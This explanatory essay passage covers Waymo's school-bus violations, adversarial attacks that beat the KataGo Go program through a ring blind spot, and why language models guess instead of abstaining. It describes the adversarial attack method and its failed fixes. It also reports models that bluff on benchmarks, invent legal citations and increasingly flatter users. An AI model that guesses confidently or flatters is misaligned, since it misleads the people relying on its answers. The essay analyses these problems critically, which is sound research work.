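| 13 January to 31 March 2026 | 2 | 0.2 |

This is a substantial fall, though the second period includes the Thanksgiving and winter holidays, when few school buses run. Pickford was right that the violations had not stopped, but the figures don't support the stronger claim that the fleet was learning nothing.

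On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query, a review of whether the December recall fixed the problem. The query covers 2,895 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, about three quarters of the cars the company owns. NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

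That suggests the fix fell short, but it doesn't mean that the fix did nothing. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before Waymo replaced it, whereas NHTSA had nearly a year afterward to collect reports. Waymo's weekly mileage also grew, and the company says it exceeded four million by the time its cars had driven 170 million miles in total. Most of the incidents could therefore fall after November even if the rate per mile had dropped by three quarters.

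Most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after the software fix, but Austin's public figures show 19 violations before the fix and seven after. NHTSA must therefore have counted incidents missing from Austin's figures or left out many of the early ones. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA marked its total as confidential, so outsiders can't check which it did. Atlanta's schools recorded six violations, too few to explain the difference.

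Waymo replies that it has greatly improved its cars' behavior around school buses and has received no citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That period includes the summer vacation, which leaves roughly twenty weeks of school. Austin alone would have issued about 30 tickets at the previous autumn's rate, or about a dozen at the winter rate. Even at the lower rate, chance alone would almost never produce zero tickets. If Waymo's statement is correct and the district was still issuing tickets as before, something had improved, possibly the software, the answers from remote assistants, or the routes, which may now avoid the buses. But a citation requires a camera and a police officer who reviews the video, so a year without citations in a city whose buses have no cameras would be very weak evidence that the cars were stopping.

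### Do human drivers learn from a ticket?

According to Pickford, about 98% of the drivers who received a ticket in the first semester did not receive a second one. "That tells us that the person is learning," he told the Austin station KXAN, as quoted in The Autopian's *Waymo Robotaxis Are Still Not Stopping For School Buses*. The Waymos, by contrast, had 24 tickets.

The 98% is weaker evidence than it sounds, because few drivers get a ticket at all. The district had issued a little over 7,000 tickets. Koopman puts the area's population at about 700,000 and estimates that about 1% of human drivers were caught. By that estimate, 99% of drivers went the semester without a ticket, most of them without any lesson from the police.

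Suppose that nobody learns anything from a ticket and that tickets fall on drivers purely by chance, at an average of λ per driver. The share of ticketed drivers who get at least one more is then

(1 − e^(−λ) − λe^(−λ)) / (1 − e^(−λ)) ≈ λ/2

With λ at 0.01, this comes to 0.5%, so 99.5% of ticketed drivers would not get a second ticket even if none of them learned from the first. The actual repeat rate is 2%, which is four times as high and twice the average driver's 1% chance of getting any ticket. The likely reason is that some drivers are more careless than others or follow a school bus to work every morning. Tickets may still have improved these drivers' behavior, since the repeat rate might have been 4% or 10% without them, but we can't tell that from the 98% who didn't get a second ticket.

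Hafezizadeh came closer to a before-and-after comparison. He told School Transportation News that violations had fallen from between 10,000 and 12,000 a year to a little over 7,000 since the district began its current camera program, and that there were fewer repeat offenders. This would be better evidence if the 7,000 covered a full year, but it may not. When the Waymo count still stood at 19, NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reported more than 6,700 citations since August. At that pace, the district would have passed 10,000 well before the summer.

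Pickford's comparison also treats the whole Waymo fleet as one driver. This is partly fair, because the cars share their software, and a company that promotes its fleet's experience can't reasonably object to being held accountable for the fleet's repeated errors. But Waymo had about 200 cars in Austin. If 200 random private cars each had a 1% chance of a ticket in a semester, the group would expect two tickets and have about a 60% chance of getting at least two, so most such groups of human drivers would fail to learn by Pickford's standard.

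Koopman makes the comparison per car, which is better. He sets 24 violations among 200 Waymos, or 12%, against the 1% for human drivers. A robotaxi drives much more than a private car, though. Two million miles a week spread over two or three thousand cars is between about 650 and 1,000 miles each, perhaps three or four times what a private car covers. That would bring the twelvefold gap down to a factor of three or four. It is still a poor result for a company that told Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) that the November update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. (Most of the 24 violations came before that update, so they can't refute the claim either.)

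Measuring performance here requires knowing how often a car meets a stopped school bus and what it does then, and miles driven are only a substitute for that. Twenty violations would bring the same number of tickets whether they came from 1,000 encounters or 100,000. Bus cameras alone can't provide the violation rate, because the system forwards footage only when it detects a likely violation, so drivers who stop properly aren't counted. Waymo's own records should include its cars' correct stops.

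A fair test would calculate violations per encounter for each software release, so that a regression would appear as a higher rate and a successful fix as a lower one. It would also separate cars that never stopped from cars that stopped and then drove on, and mark the cases in which the car relied on a remote assistant's answer. For human drivers, someone would have to watch a sample of unedited video from the same streets at the same hours and count how many drivers stopped. To find out whether drivers learn from tickets, the district could then compare ticketed drivers' violations per encounter before and after the ticket.

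### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's strongest reply to its critics is its overall crash record, which has little to do with school buses. In June 2026, the company published an analysis of more than 220 million miles that its cars had driven with no human at the wheel through the end of March (Waymo, 2026). Compared with human drivers in the same areas, the cars had 94% fewer crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries, and 82% fewer that caused any reported injury. If these figures are even roughly right, replacing human drivers with Waymos on those streets would prevent many injuries, and keeping the cars off the road for several hours a day might well lead to more injuries than it prevented.

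Waymo counts its crashes of each severity and divides by the miles driven. It includes every crash regardless of fault, which avoids arguments about blame. It then compares the result with the average rate for human drivers on surface streets in the cities where it operates. For serious injuries, Waymo's safety website lists the 94% reduction as 47 fewer crashes, which implies that human drivers would have had about 50 and Waymo had about three.

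According to Quartz (2026), the research has been peer reviewed and the crash data also go to federal authorities, but analysts consider it a limitation that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance. Koopman has a more fundamental objection. Most of the miles come from earlier versions of the software, so they are weak evidence about the current version. The August release strengthens this objection because it broke a behavior that the cars had presumably managed before. Koopman also thinks that an average is the wrong standard, and that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in each situation and stay out of situations where it isn't.

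Waymo's published comparisons partly show whether its record has improved with experience. The earliest figure comes from a study of 56.7 million miles that eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* summarized.

| Miles analyzed | Serious-injury crashes | Airbag crashes | Crashes with any injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56.7 million | 85% fewer | not reported by eWeek | not reported by eWeek |
| Over 170 million | 92% fewer | 83% fewer | 82% fewer |
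| Over 220 million | 94% fewer | 82% fewer | 82% fewer |

The apparent learning curve in the serious-injury column rests on very few crashes. If human drivers' rate stayed the same throughout, the percentages correspond to about two serious crashes by 57 million miles, three by 170 million and still three by 220 million. If Waymo hadn't improved after 170 million miles, it would have had about one more serious crash on average in the next 50 million, and about a 40% chance of having none.

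The injury figures involve far more crashes, and they are flat. They could be flat even if the cars are still improving, because each analysis includes all the miles in the one before it, which dilutes recent progress. If Waymo's crash rate fell by 17% with every doubling of its miles, as the North Carolina teenagers' rate did with every doubling of their months on the road, going from 170 to 220 million miles would move the figure only from 82% to about 83%. Waymo also added Atlanta in the latest analysis, and a new city can hide improvement in the old ones. The figures show that the cars were already far safer than human drivers at 57 million miles, but they give no clear sign that the next 160 million made much difference to ordinary injuries.

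The crash record also provides little evidence about how robotaxis behave around school buses, because it leaves out illegal passes in which no one is hit. According to NHTSA, other vehicles struck and killed 36 children near school buses nationwide from 2014 to 2023. With deaths that rare, a fleet could pass stopped buses for years without any visible effect on its injury statistics. Waymo's safety record can therefore be real without being evidence that the company has solved its school-bus problem.

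Driving in new conditions has also revealed other faults. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed in May, Waymo reported that on faster roads its cars might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping. In June, Waymo recalled cars that could enter closed construction zones on freeways and keep driving at speed. According to NHTSA's acknowledgment of that recall, Waymo restricted freeway driving while its engineers worked on a fix. The Austin district had asked for a similar restriction around school buses. Restricting where cars drive has an advantage over a software fix because a car that stays away from a hazard can't mishandle it.

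Waymo's cars will soon encounter many more school buses. The company provided about 400,000 rides a week in February 2026 and hoped to reach a million by the end of the year, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026). In October, Claims Journal carried reports of a plan to expand the fleet fivefold, to 20,000 cars. About 300 cars of a newer model, the Ojai, were already in service, according to AutoTechInsight's *Waymo opens Ojai robo-taxi to all riders in three US markets* (2026). The federal query into the fifth-generation system doesn't cover that model. If the fleet grows fivefold and each car passes stopped buses half as often, there will still be two and a half times as many violations.

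## Go programs that lose to a strategy amateurs can copy

A robotaxi's driving improves only when engineers change its software. Programs that play the board game Go need much less help because they train through practice, playing games and updating their weights based on the results. If enough practice could remove all of a program's serious errors, it should have done so in Go.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to control more of the board than the other. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling the last empty point next to it. The rules are short and never change, and every game produces a clear result.

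KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public when researchers attacked it in 2022, learned by playing against itself (self-play). Given a position, its neural network assigns a probability to each possible move and estimates who will win. Before each move, a search uses these outputs to look ahead and usually finds a better move than the network would pick alone. Training then adjusts the network's weights to bring its move probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimates of the winner closer to the actual results. The improved network plays the next batch of games.

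By mid-2022, KataGo had played about 56.6 million training games. A person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000. KataGo's practice also met most of the conditions under which novices improve. It learned from its own losses, the right answers never changed, and it practiced on the same board used in real games. Going by its estimated rating, KataGo would beat the world's top-ranked player about 98% of the time, even with a fairly shallow search.

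### A ring of stones

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against frozen copies of KataGo, which could not learn from their losses, and it could look up which moves KataGo's network favored in any position. An early version won by getting KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. This worked only when KataGo searched very little, and a hand-written rule against early passing stopped it completely. The researchers then trained a new adversary against the patched program for about a million games, and it found a much more serious weakness.

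The new adversary builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and gradually fills the empty points next to it, until it can capture the whole ring and win. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the small group inside it. But its network typically puts KataGo's chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often lowers that estimate only one move before the capture, too late to save the ring.

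KataGo measures its search in visits, each roughly one position examined. At 4,096 visits per move, which makes it much stronger than any human, it lost 97% of 1,000 games to the adversary. More search helped, but KataGo still lost 82% of 50 games at a million visits per move and 72% of 50 at ten million, where one move can take more than an hour on a good home computer. Yet the adversary plays Go badly, and most amateurs can beat it.

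One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, learned the strategy by studying the adversary's games. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) describes Pelrine as a very strong amateur. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games, without computer help, against a KataGo bot that was the strongest on a popular Go server. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat almost anyone almost every time. Weaker players may be able to copy the strategy too. In the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a user mentioned a report that a 5-kyu player, a middling amateur rank, had used it successfully.

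Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. The same adversary, with no further training, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both of which play better than any human. Those rates are low, but a program that loses to amateurs should never beat either one. People have since used the strategy by hand against both programs and two others.

### Why practice missed it

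A blind spot is a kind of situation in which an otherwise strong system fails systematically. Self-play can easily leave one, because the program trains only on positions it tends to reach. Large rings are rare in Go, and KataGo's developer, David Wu, has guessed that they matter in fewer than one ordinary game in a thousand.

Wu suspects that the network learned a shortcut for judging whether a group is safe. To judge safety, the network has to count the empty points next to the group, but it passes information only between neighboring points, one step at a time. Adding up the counts along a chain of stones works if the chain has ends. If the chain forms a ring, the network may count the same empty points repeatedly as information goes around, and so judge a doomed group to be safe. A correct method would be harder to learn and would rarely improve the result.

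Rarity can't be the whole explanation, though, because even one game in two thousand would have given KataGo about 28,000 games with rings, far more than any human has played. KataGo probably kept its blind spot because its opponent shared it. If the network rates a ring as safe, it is unlikely to attack the ring when playing the other side, so the ring survives and the result seems to confirm the rating. A driver who follows too closely every day and arrives safely is misled in much the same way. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) also suspect self-play, suggesting in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that playing only against an identical opponent may discourage exploration.

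*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) describes the same limitation in other games. It cites an argument that programs trained this way can become effective "champions" without becoming true "experts", and evidence that practice games that always begin from the opening position teach too little about important positions deep in the game.

Language models may have a similar problem with unfamiliar positions, even in tic-tac-toe. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B failed to complete 8 of 100 games against a perfect opponent, and 23 of 100 against one that sometimes made weaker moves. The weaker moves probably led to positions that are rare in the model's training data.

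A simple formula shows how a good average can hide a blind spot:

overall error rate = (1 − p)·a + p·b

Suppose that 0.1% of situations fall in a program's blind spot, where its error rate is 95%, and that its error rate everywhere else is 2%. The overall error rate is then about 2.1%. If practice halves the error rate outside the blind spot and leaves the blind spot untouched, the overall rate falls to about 1.1%, and a plot of it would look like a healthy learning curve. An adversary can raise the overall rate without making the program any worse, by steering nearly every game into the blind spot so that many more situations fall there.

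### Three attempts at a fix

Wu first tried giving KataGo the missing experience. From December 2022, 0.08% of its training games started from positions in which a ring was already forming, and Wu later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. This stopped the original adversary from winning. But when Tseng and colleagues trained that adversary further against KataGo's December 2023 network, it won 65% of games with a slightly different ring. Another adversary exploited an unrelated weakness, getting KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, and won 91% of games against KataGo with a shallower search.

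Wu added examples of both attacks to KataGo's training. By May 2024, the ring attack's win rate had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the other attack won none of 200 games. The researchers then trained another adversary, which built a larger, longer ring and won 75% of games. Its training, including all earlier stages, used only 9% as much computing power as KataGo's.

Tseng and colleagues then tried to automate this contest by putting the 2022 network through nine rounds of training. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. KataGo learned to beat every earlier adversary and kept that ability, probably because the old games stayed in its training data. But the adversary from the last round still beat KataGo in 59% of games. The training also seems to have harmed KataGo's ordinary play, since the original 2022 network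 beat the final version in 66% of their games.

Tseng and colleagues also changed the network's architecture. KataGo's network is convolutional, so information spreads between neighboring points, as Wu described. A transformer, the design behind language models, can relate any two points on the board directly. They trained one from scratch by self-play until it could beat professionals, winning two games out of three. The original adversary won only 2.5% of games against the transformer, but a retrained one won 78%.

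| KataGo network or defense | Wins for an earlier attack | Wins for a newly trained attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 network, no defense | – | 97% |
| Ring positions added (December 2023) | 0% | 65% |
| More positions added (May 2024) | 3% | 75% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | a few percent | 59% |
| Transformer | 2.5% | 78% |

The programs targeted by the new attacks used 4,096 search visits per move, except the transformer, which used 65,536 because it needs more search to play well.

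Each defense worked against the attacks it had already faced but failed against variants, much as Waymo's November update may have corrected one cause of illegal passes and left others. The defenses still helped somewhat. Two further adversaries trained against the nine-round network won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits, but only about 5% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program safe. Finding those attacks is the harder part, because over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to resist them.

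A different architecture may also help more than the transformer result suggests. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined convolutional and transformer designs in one network. In games started from positions with rings, the original adversary beat this hybrid 24% of the time and a purely convolutional network 70% of the time. However, they didn't train a new adversary against the hybrid, and the pure transformer also looked safe until someone trained one against it. Both networks had learned from a million games between strong human players, so a program can acquire this blind spot without self-play. Presumably large rings are rare in human games too.

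### Is the weakness still there?

KataGo has kept training since these results, and in May 2024 it began to release larger networks, which Tseng and colleagues did not test. Nobody seems to have published a comparable attack on them. The newer networks may well resist every attack described above, but each earlier network that resisted the known attacks lost to a newly trained attack, so it would be surprising if the newer ones did not.

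An optional KataGo feature from October 2025 helps with blind spots during game analysis, according to the release notes for *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026). If the user moves deeper into a line of play and KataGo finds a good move it had missed, it is much more likely to find that move when the user steps back. This is experience within a session, like a clerk's correction in a model's context, and does not change the network's weights. The May 2026 release added experimental support for training transformers, but Tseng and colleagues' results suggest that using transformers will not be enough to remove the weakness.

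### How people compare

A strong human player who lost a game this way would probably see the mistake and avoid it next time, whatever the shape of the ring. Tseng and colleagues write that humans find the variants equally easy to handle, and that a person who could beat one could almost certainly beat them all. This is an expert's judgment, and nobody has tested it by teaching players one variant and trying them on the others. But when Wang and colleagues let the public play their adversary online, even novices could beat it. KataGo needed several hundred million training steps before the original adversary's win rate fell sharply, and the next variant still beat it.

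One could object that the comparison is unfair because the adversary played about a million games against an opponent that couldn't learn, and could check that opponent's likely reply to any move. No human champion has faced such a test, and people have exploitable habits too. The test is also far harsher than ordinary use, and the blind spot hardly matters to someone who just wants a game analyzed. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either weakness before they did.

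Tseng and colleagues answer the first part of this objection well by asking whether a person of ordinary skill, taking over at the critical moment and without hindsight, would reliably do much better. KataGo fails this test because an amateur would capture the stones inside the ring. Humans have other weaknesses, but that doesn't help someone who has replaced a human with a program and kept only the checks designed for human errors.

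The second part is right about uses in which nobody gains from a failure. It is less reassuring for an assistant that pays invoices, because a forger can profit by sending variants until one gets through. Finding the weakness may be slow and expensive, but Pelrine was able to copy the adversary's strategy using only the records of its games. Every copy of a release has the same weights, so a forged invoice that gets past one customer's assistant may well get past all the others.

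## Language models that answer when they do not know

KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99% when its stones were nearly lost. Language models can sound just as sure about facts they never learned. In May 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a strong model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, who works at OpenAI, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

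In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give two reasons why language models answer when they do not know. Learning from text makes some false statements almost unavoidable at first, and the tests that developers later use to compare models reward guessing.

### Facts that appear only once

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to imitate an enormous collection of text, and the result is called a base model. In post-training, developers adjust the base model until it behaves like an assistant.

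Kalai and colleagues start with the base model and assume, generously, that everything in its training text is true. They compare writing a true statement with judging whether a given statement is true. Imagine a judging test in which half the statements are true and half are random falsehoods. Any language model can take this test if the examiner counts a statement as "judged true" whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. They then prove that

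error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − (acceptable answers ÷ wrong answers) − δ

The last two terms are small for birthdays. One is small because each person has 364 wrong dates and only one right one. The other, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is, and pretraining pushes it toward zero. The factor of 2 makes sense for a fact that follows no pattern and that the model never read. The model can only guess whether a given date is right, so it errs half the time, while a date it writes itself is almost certainly wrong.

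The mathematician Alan Turing found a way to estimate how often such facts come up. Suppose the training text contains a billion statements of arbitrary facts such as birthdays, and 200 million of them concern a person whom no other statement mentions. If someone removed one of those 200 million, nothing in the remaining text would reveal the fact. That is true of a fifth of the statements, so about a fifth of any further statements from the same source would also concern people missing from the training text. Kalai and colleagues call this fifth the singleton rate, and prove that with at least 99% probability

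error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2 ÷ (wrong answers per question) − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ

where N is the number of training statements. With a billion statements and 364 wrong dates per person, the two middle terms come to about half a percentage point each. A well-calibrated base model would therefore get at least 19% or so of these facts wrong. The result extends Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which did not cover questions put to a model or the answer "I don't know".

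A model might perfectly remember all 200 million facts that it read only once. They matter because their number indicates how many facts it never read, and a model that imitates its source will also write about the people whose facts it never read.

The floor on errors applies to models of any size or design. More training text lowers it only by reducing the share of facts that appear only once, and a larger collection of text introduces new obscure people as well as repeating facts about the old ones. Answering users' questions doesn't lower the floor, because the model's weights stay fixed.

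Other false statements have causes that are easier to remove. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered either 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. The model receives text in chunks such as "EEP" instead of single letters, which makes counting letters awkward. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and got the right answer, 1. Real training text also contains errors, which models can repeat.

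Kalai and colleagues disagree with writers who have concluded that hallucination is inevitable, because the minimum error rate they derive applies only to calibrated base models. A program could answer only the questions covered by a database or a calculator, say "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate. It would imitate human writing poorly, but post-training no longer aims purely at imitation.

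### Tests on which guessing pays

Post-training could therefore teach a model to decline to answer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave "I don't know" no credit, the same as a wrong answer. The tenth gave it partial credit, though possibly less than a fair answer containing a falsehood.

Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and have a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If one abstains on the other 40 and scores 60, the one that guesses will score about 70 and rank higher, despite making about 30 false statements. Guessing never lowers the score, however unlikely the guess is to be right, because wrong answers carry no penalty.

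Kalai and colleagues propose to state a confidence threshold t in each question's instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right can then expect to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

by answering. This is above zero when p(1 − t) is greater than (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. Answering therefore pays only when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold.

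For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 80% sure gains an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering, while one that is 70% sure loses 0.2. (Kalai and colleagues give the penalty for this threshold as 2, but that contradicts their formula and would make answering worthwhile at any confidence above two-thirds.) With a penalty of 3, the guesser's score in the example falls from 70 to −20, while the model that abstained still has 60.

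The right threshold depends on how much harm an error does. A firm that loses nine times as much from a wrong ledger entry as it gains from a right one should want t = 0.9, whereas someone brainstorming titles may be happy with t = 0. Kalai and colleagues think no single penalty would suit every use, so they want the test to state one, even if the number is somewhat arbitrary. They would also rather change the established benchmarks than add new hallucination tests, which developers can ignore as long as the main leaderboards reward guessing.

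This account of the incentives is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues didn't test it by training the same model under both scoring rules. The remedy also requires a model's confidence to be a usable guide to how likely it is to be wrong. There is some evidence that it is. GPT-4's base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions but became less so after reinforcement learning, so further training can damage a useful signal.

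### More knowledge and more falsehoods

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the firm's benchmark, which tests what a model can recall using 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The firm revised the benchmark in October 2026 to remove questions that had become too easy, and the new version has 3,000.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports a net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones and has no penalty for abstaining. In Kalai and colleagues' terms, it uses a penalty of 1 and a threshold of 50%. It also reports a "hallucination rate":

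hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + declined)

The name is misleading, because a rate of 57% does not mean that 57% of a model's answers are false. It means that when the model failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 57% of the time. To get the share of all questions that a model answers falsely, multiply the rate by the share it didn't get right:

false answers = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

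One model can therefore know more than another and still make more false statements. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* gives figures for two older models, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows what these figures imply per 100 questions and also covers two newer Anthropic models.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
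|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 33 | 24 | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 54 | 40 | 6 | 88% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67 | 24 | 9 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (revised questions) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% |

Gemini 3 Pro gave 11 more right answers than Opus 4.5 and 7 more wrong ones. It ranked higher on the net score, but someone who acted on every answer would have acted on more wrong answers with Gemini 3 Pro than with Opus 4.5.

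Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum effort setting, has the highest accuracy and the highest net score on the current list. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at medium effort, and Gemini 4 Argon share the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Even if Carbon had answered no questions correctly, it would have answered at most 4% of them wrongly, a third of Fable's figure. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has the next lowest rate, 8%.

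A model with a low hallucination rate is not necessarily useful, though. A program that answered "I don't know" to everything would have a hallucination rate of zero and a net score of zero. The rate can also rise while the number of false statements falls. If a model went from 50 right and 30 wrong answers on 100 questions to 80 right and 15 wrong, its false statements would halve, but its hallucination rate would rise from 60% to 75%.

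### From larger models to later releases

A few years ago, larger models seemed to be getting worse at abstaining. *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (Nature, September 2024), reported this trend. According to OODA Loop's summary, *Bigger AI chatbots more inclined to spew nonsense*, larger and more refined models gave more accurate answers but avoided fewer questions, so wrong answers made up a larger share of the responses that were not accurate. That share is nearly the same measure as Artificial Analysis's hallucination rate.

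Zhou and colleagues also found that errors often didn't match people's sense of which questions were hard, so users couldn't assume that a model would be right on easy ones. They later collected dozens of examples of the same problems in newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but these anecdotal examples can't show how common the problems were.

The link between model size and guessing has since weakened. In autumn 2026, both tiny models and some of Google's most capable ones had very low hallucination rates. When the most knowledgeable model didn't have the right answer, it still answered wrongly more often than it abstained. Abstention now seems to depend more on the developer's training goals than on model size.

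Accuracy and abstention can also improve together across successive releases from the same developer. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. At maximum effort, the hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51%, while accuracy rose by 4 points. The gain in accuracy is too small to explain the drop in false answers, so most of the drop must have come from the newer model guessing less.

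Anthropic's models seem to have improved in a different way. Artificial Analysis listed Fable 5.1 in September with an accuracy of 67% and a net score of 43, which implies about 24 wrong answers per 100 questions. Fable 5.2 gave about 12. With Fable 5.1's hallucination rate of 73%, it would have given about 15. This suggests that about nine points of the improvement came from higher accuracy and only three from a lower hallucination rate. The split is rough because the two models were tested on different question sets, and most models score lower on the new one.

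Three OpenAI researchers and a colleague at Georgia Tech published their explanation of why models guess before GPT-5.6 Sol, with its rate of 92%, came out. A company can therefore release a model that makes an error the company already understands quite well.

Models across the industry have nevertheless improved quickly. When Artificial Analysis launched its benchmark in November 2025, *AA-Omniscience* (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. The best net score was 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. A year later, the best net score was 67, on harder questions.

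Part of the scoring has changed too. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm's main index gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on this benchmark and 5% to avoiding hallucination. A model that knows 60% of the answers and has an even chance of guessing each of the others would reach 80% accuracy by always guessing. It would earn 8 points for accuracy but none for avoiding hallucination, because it would never abstain on the questions it missed. If it abstained whenever it didn't know, it would earn 6 points for accuracy and 5 for avoiding hallucination, for a total of 11, even though guessing would score higher on accuracy alone.

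This is close to what Kalai and colleagues recommended, though it doesn't give the model a confidence level to aim for. It is hard to say how much the index has influenced developers, because customers also complain to them about false answers. Another test of knowledge and reasoning, which makes up 10% of the index, still counts only correct answers.

### People who bluff

Schneier and Sanders argued that people, unlike models, often say when they don't know. Kalai and colleagues point to students as an exception. Students guess on multiple-choice exams and bluff on written ones, because most exams don't penalize a wrong answer more than a blank. Some exams do, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT, and students learn of the penalty from the instructions. People also learn outside school that bluffing can embarrass them, for example when they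 make up a colleague's birthday. Developers, however, mostly evaluate models with exams.

People's confidence is often a poor guide to their ability too. In a 1999 study, the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning tested students on humor, grammar and logic. On average, students in the bottom quarter did better than about 12% of their peers but thought they had done better than about 62%. Critics have since argued that part of this gap is a statistical artifact, because an unlucky score can put a fairly able student in the bottom group. Even so, beginners may know too little about a subject to notice their errors.

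Experience doesn't reliably cure overconfidence, as Kahneman and Klein warned. But in the 1970s, the meteorologists Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that American weather forecasters' stated chances of rain closely matched how often it rained. Forecasters find out the next day whether it rained, while few lawyers or bookkeepers get such regular feedback on their confidence.

People and models may therefore differ more in what happens after a bluff than in how naturally honest they are about ignorance. A person caught bluffing may be more careful the next day, but a deployed model becomes more careful only if someone changes it in a way that favors declining to answer. Training on users' approval could instead favor confident answers that users have no way to check.

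### Invented cases in court

The consequences are easy to see in court filings, because an opponent or a judge can check whether a cited case exists. In 2023, a judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers who had filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. The programmer Simon Willison, who wrote about the incident at the time, recalled in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) that he had "naively assumed" the story would put other professionals on their guard.

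In April 2025, Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, began collecting court cases involving AI-hallucinated material in legal filings. He includes a case mainly when a court has found or implied that someone relied on such material. His database held 116 cases in May 2025. By 23 November 2026 it held 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

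The twentyfold rise in eighteen months doesn't show that the models got worse, because the total can only grow and Charlotin had only just started collecting cases in May 2025. The number of new cases depends on how many filings people write with AI, how often the AI invents something, how often nobody checks before filing, and how often a court notices and writes about it. If ten times as many people use a tool that errs half as often, and nothing else changes, the number of bad filings still rises fivefold.

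AI use has grown. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. But most of the cases in the database involve people representing themselves, often because they can't get a lawyer, while more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. The survey is therefore weak evidence about the people who file most of the invented citations.

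The clearest evidence about the models comes from giving old and new ones the same requests, a test that the number of users can't affect. Gubailovsky (2026), in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more"), reports a Stanford study of 50 widely cited quirks of language models. The researchers repeated the original prompts with 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half of the quirks had practically disappeared, and the newest models almost never invented references. Three problems had grown worse, including flattery. Developers may have focused on famous prompts, much as Wu trained KataGo on known attacks, so errors on less familiar requests may have fallen less.

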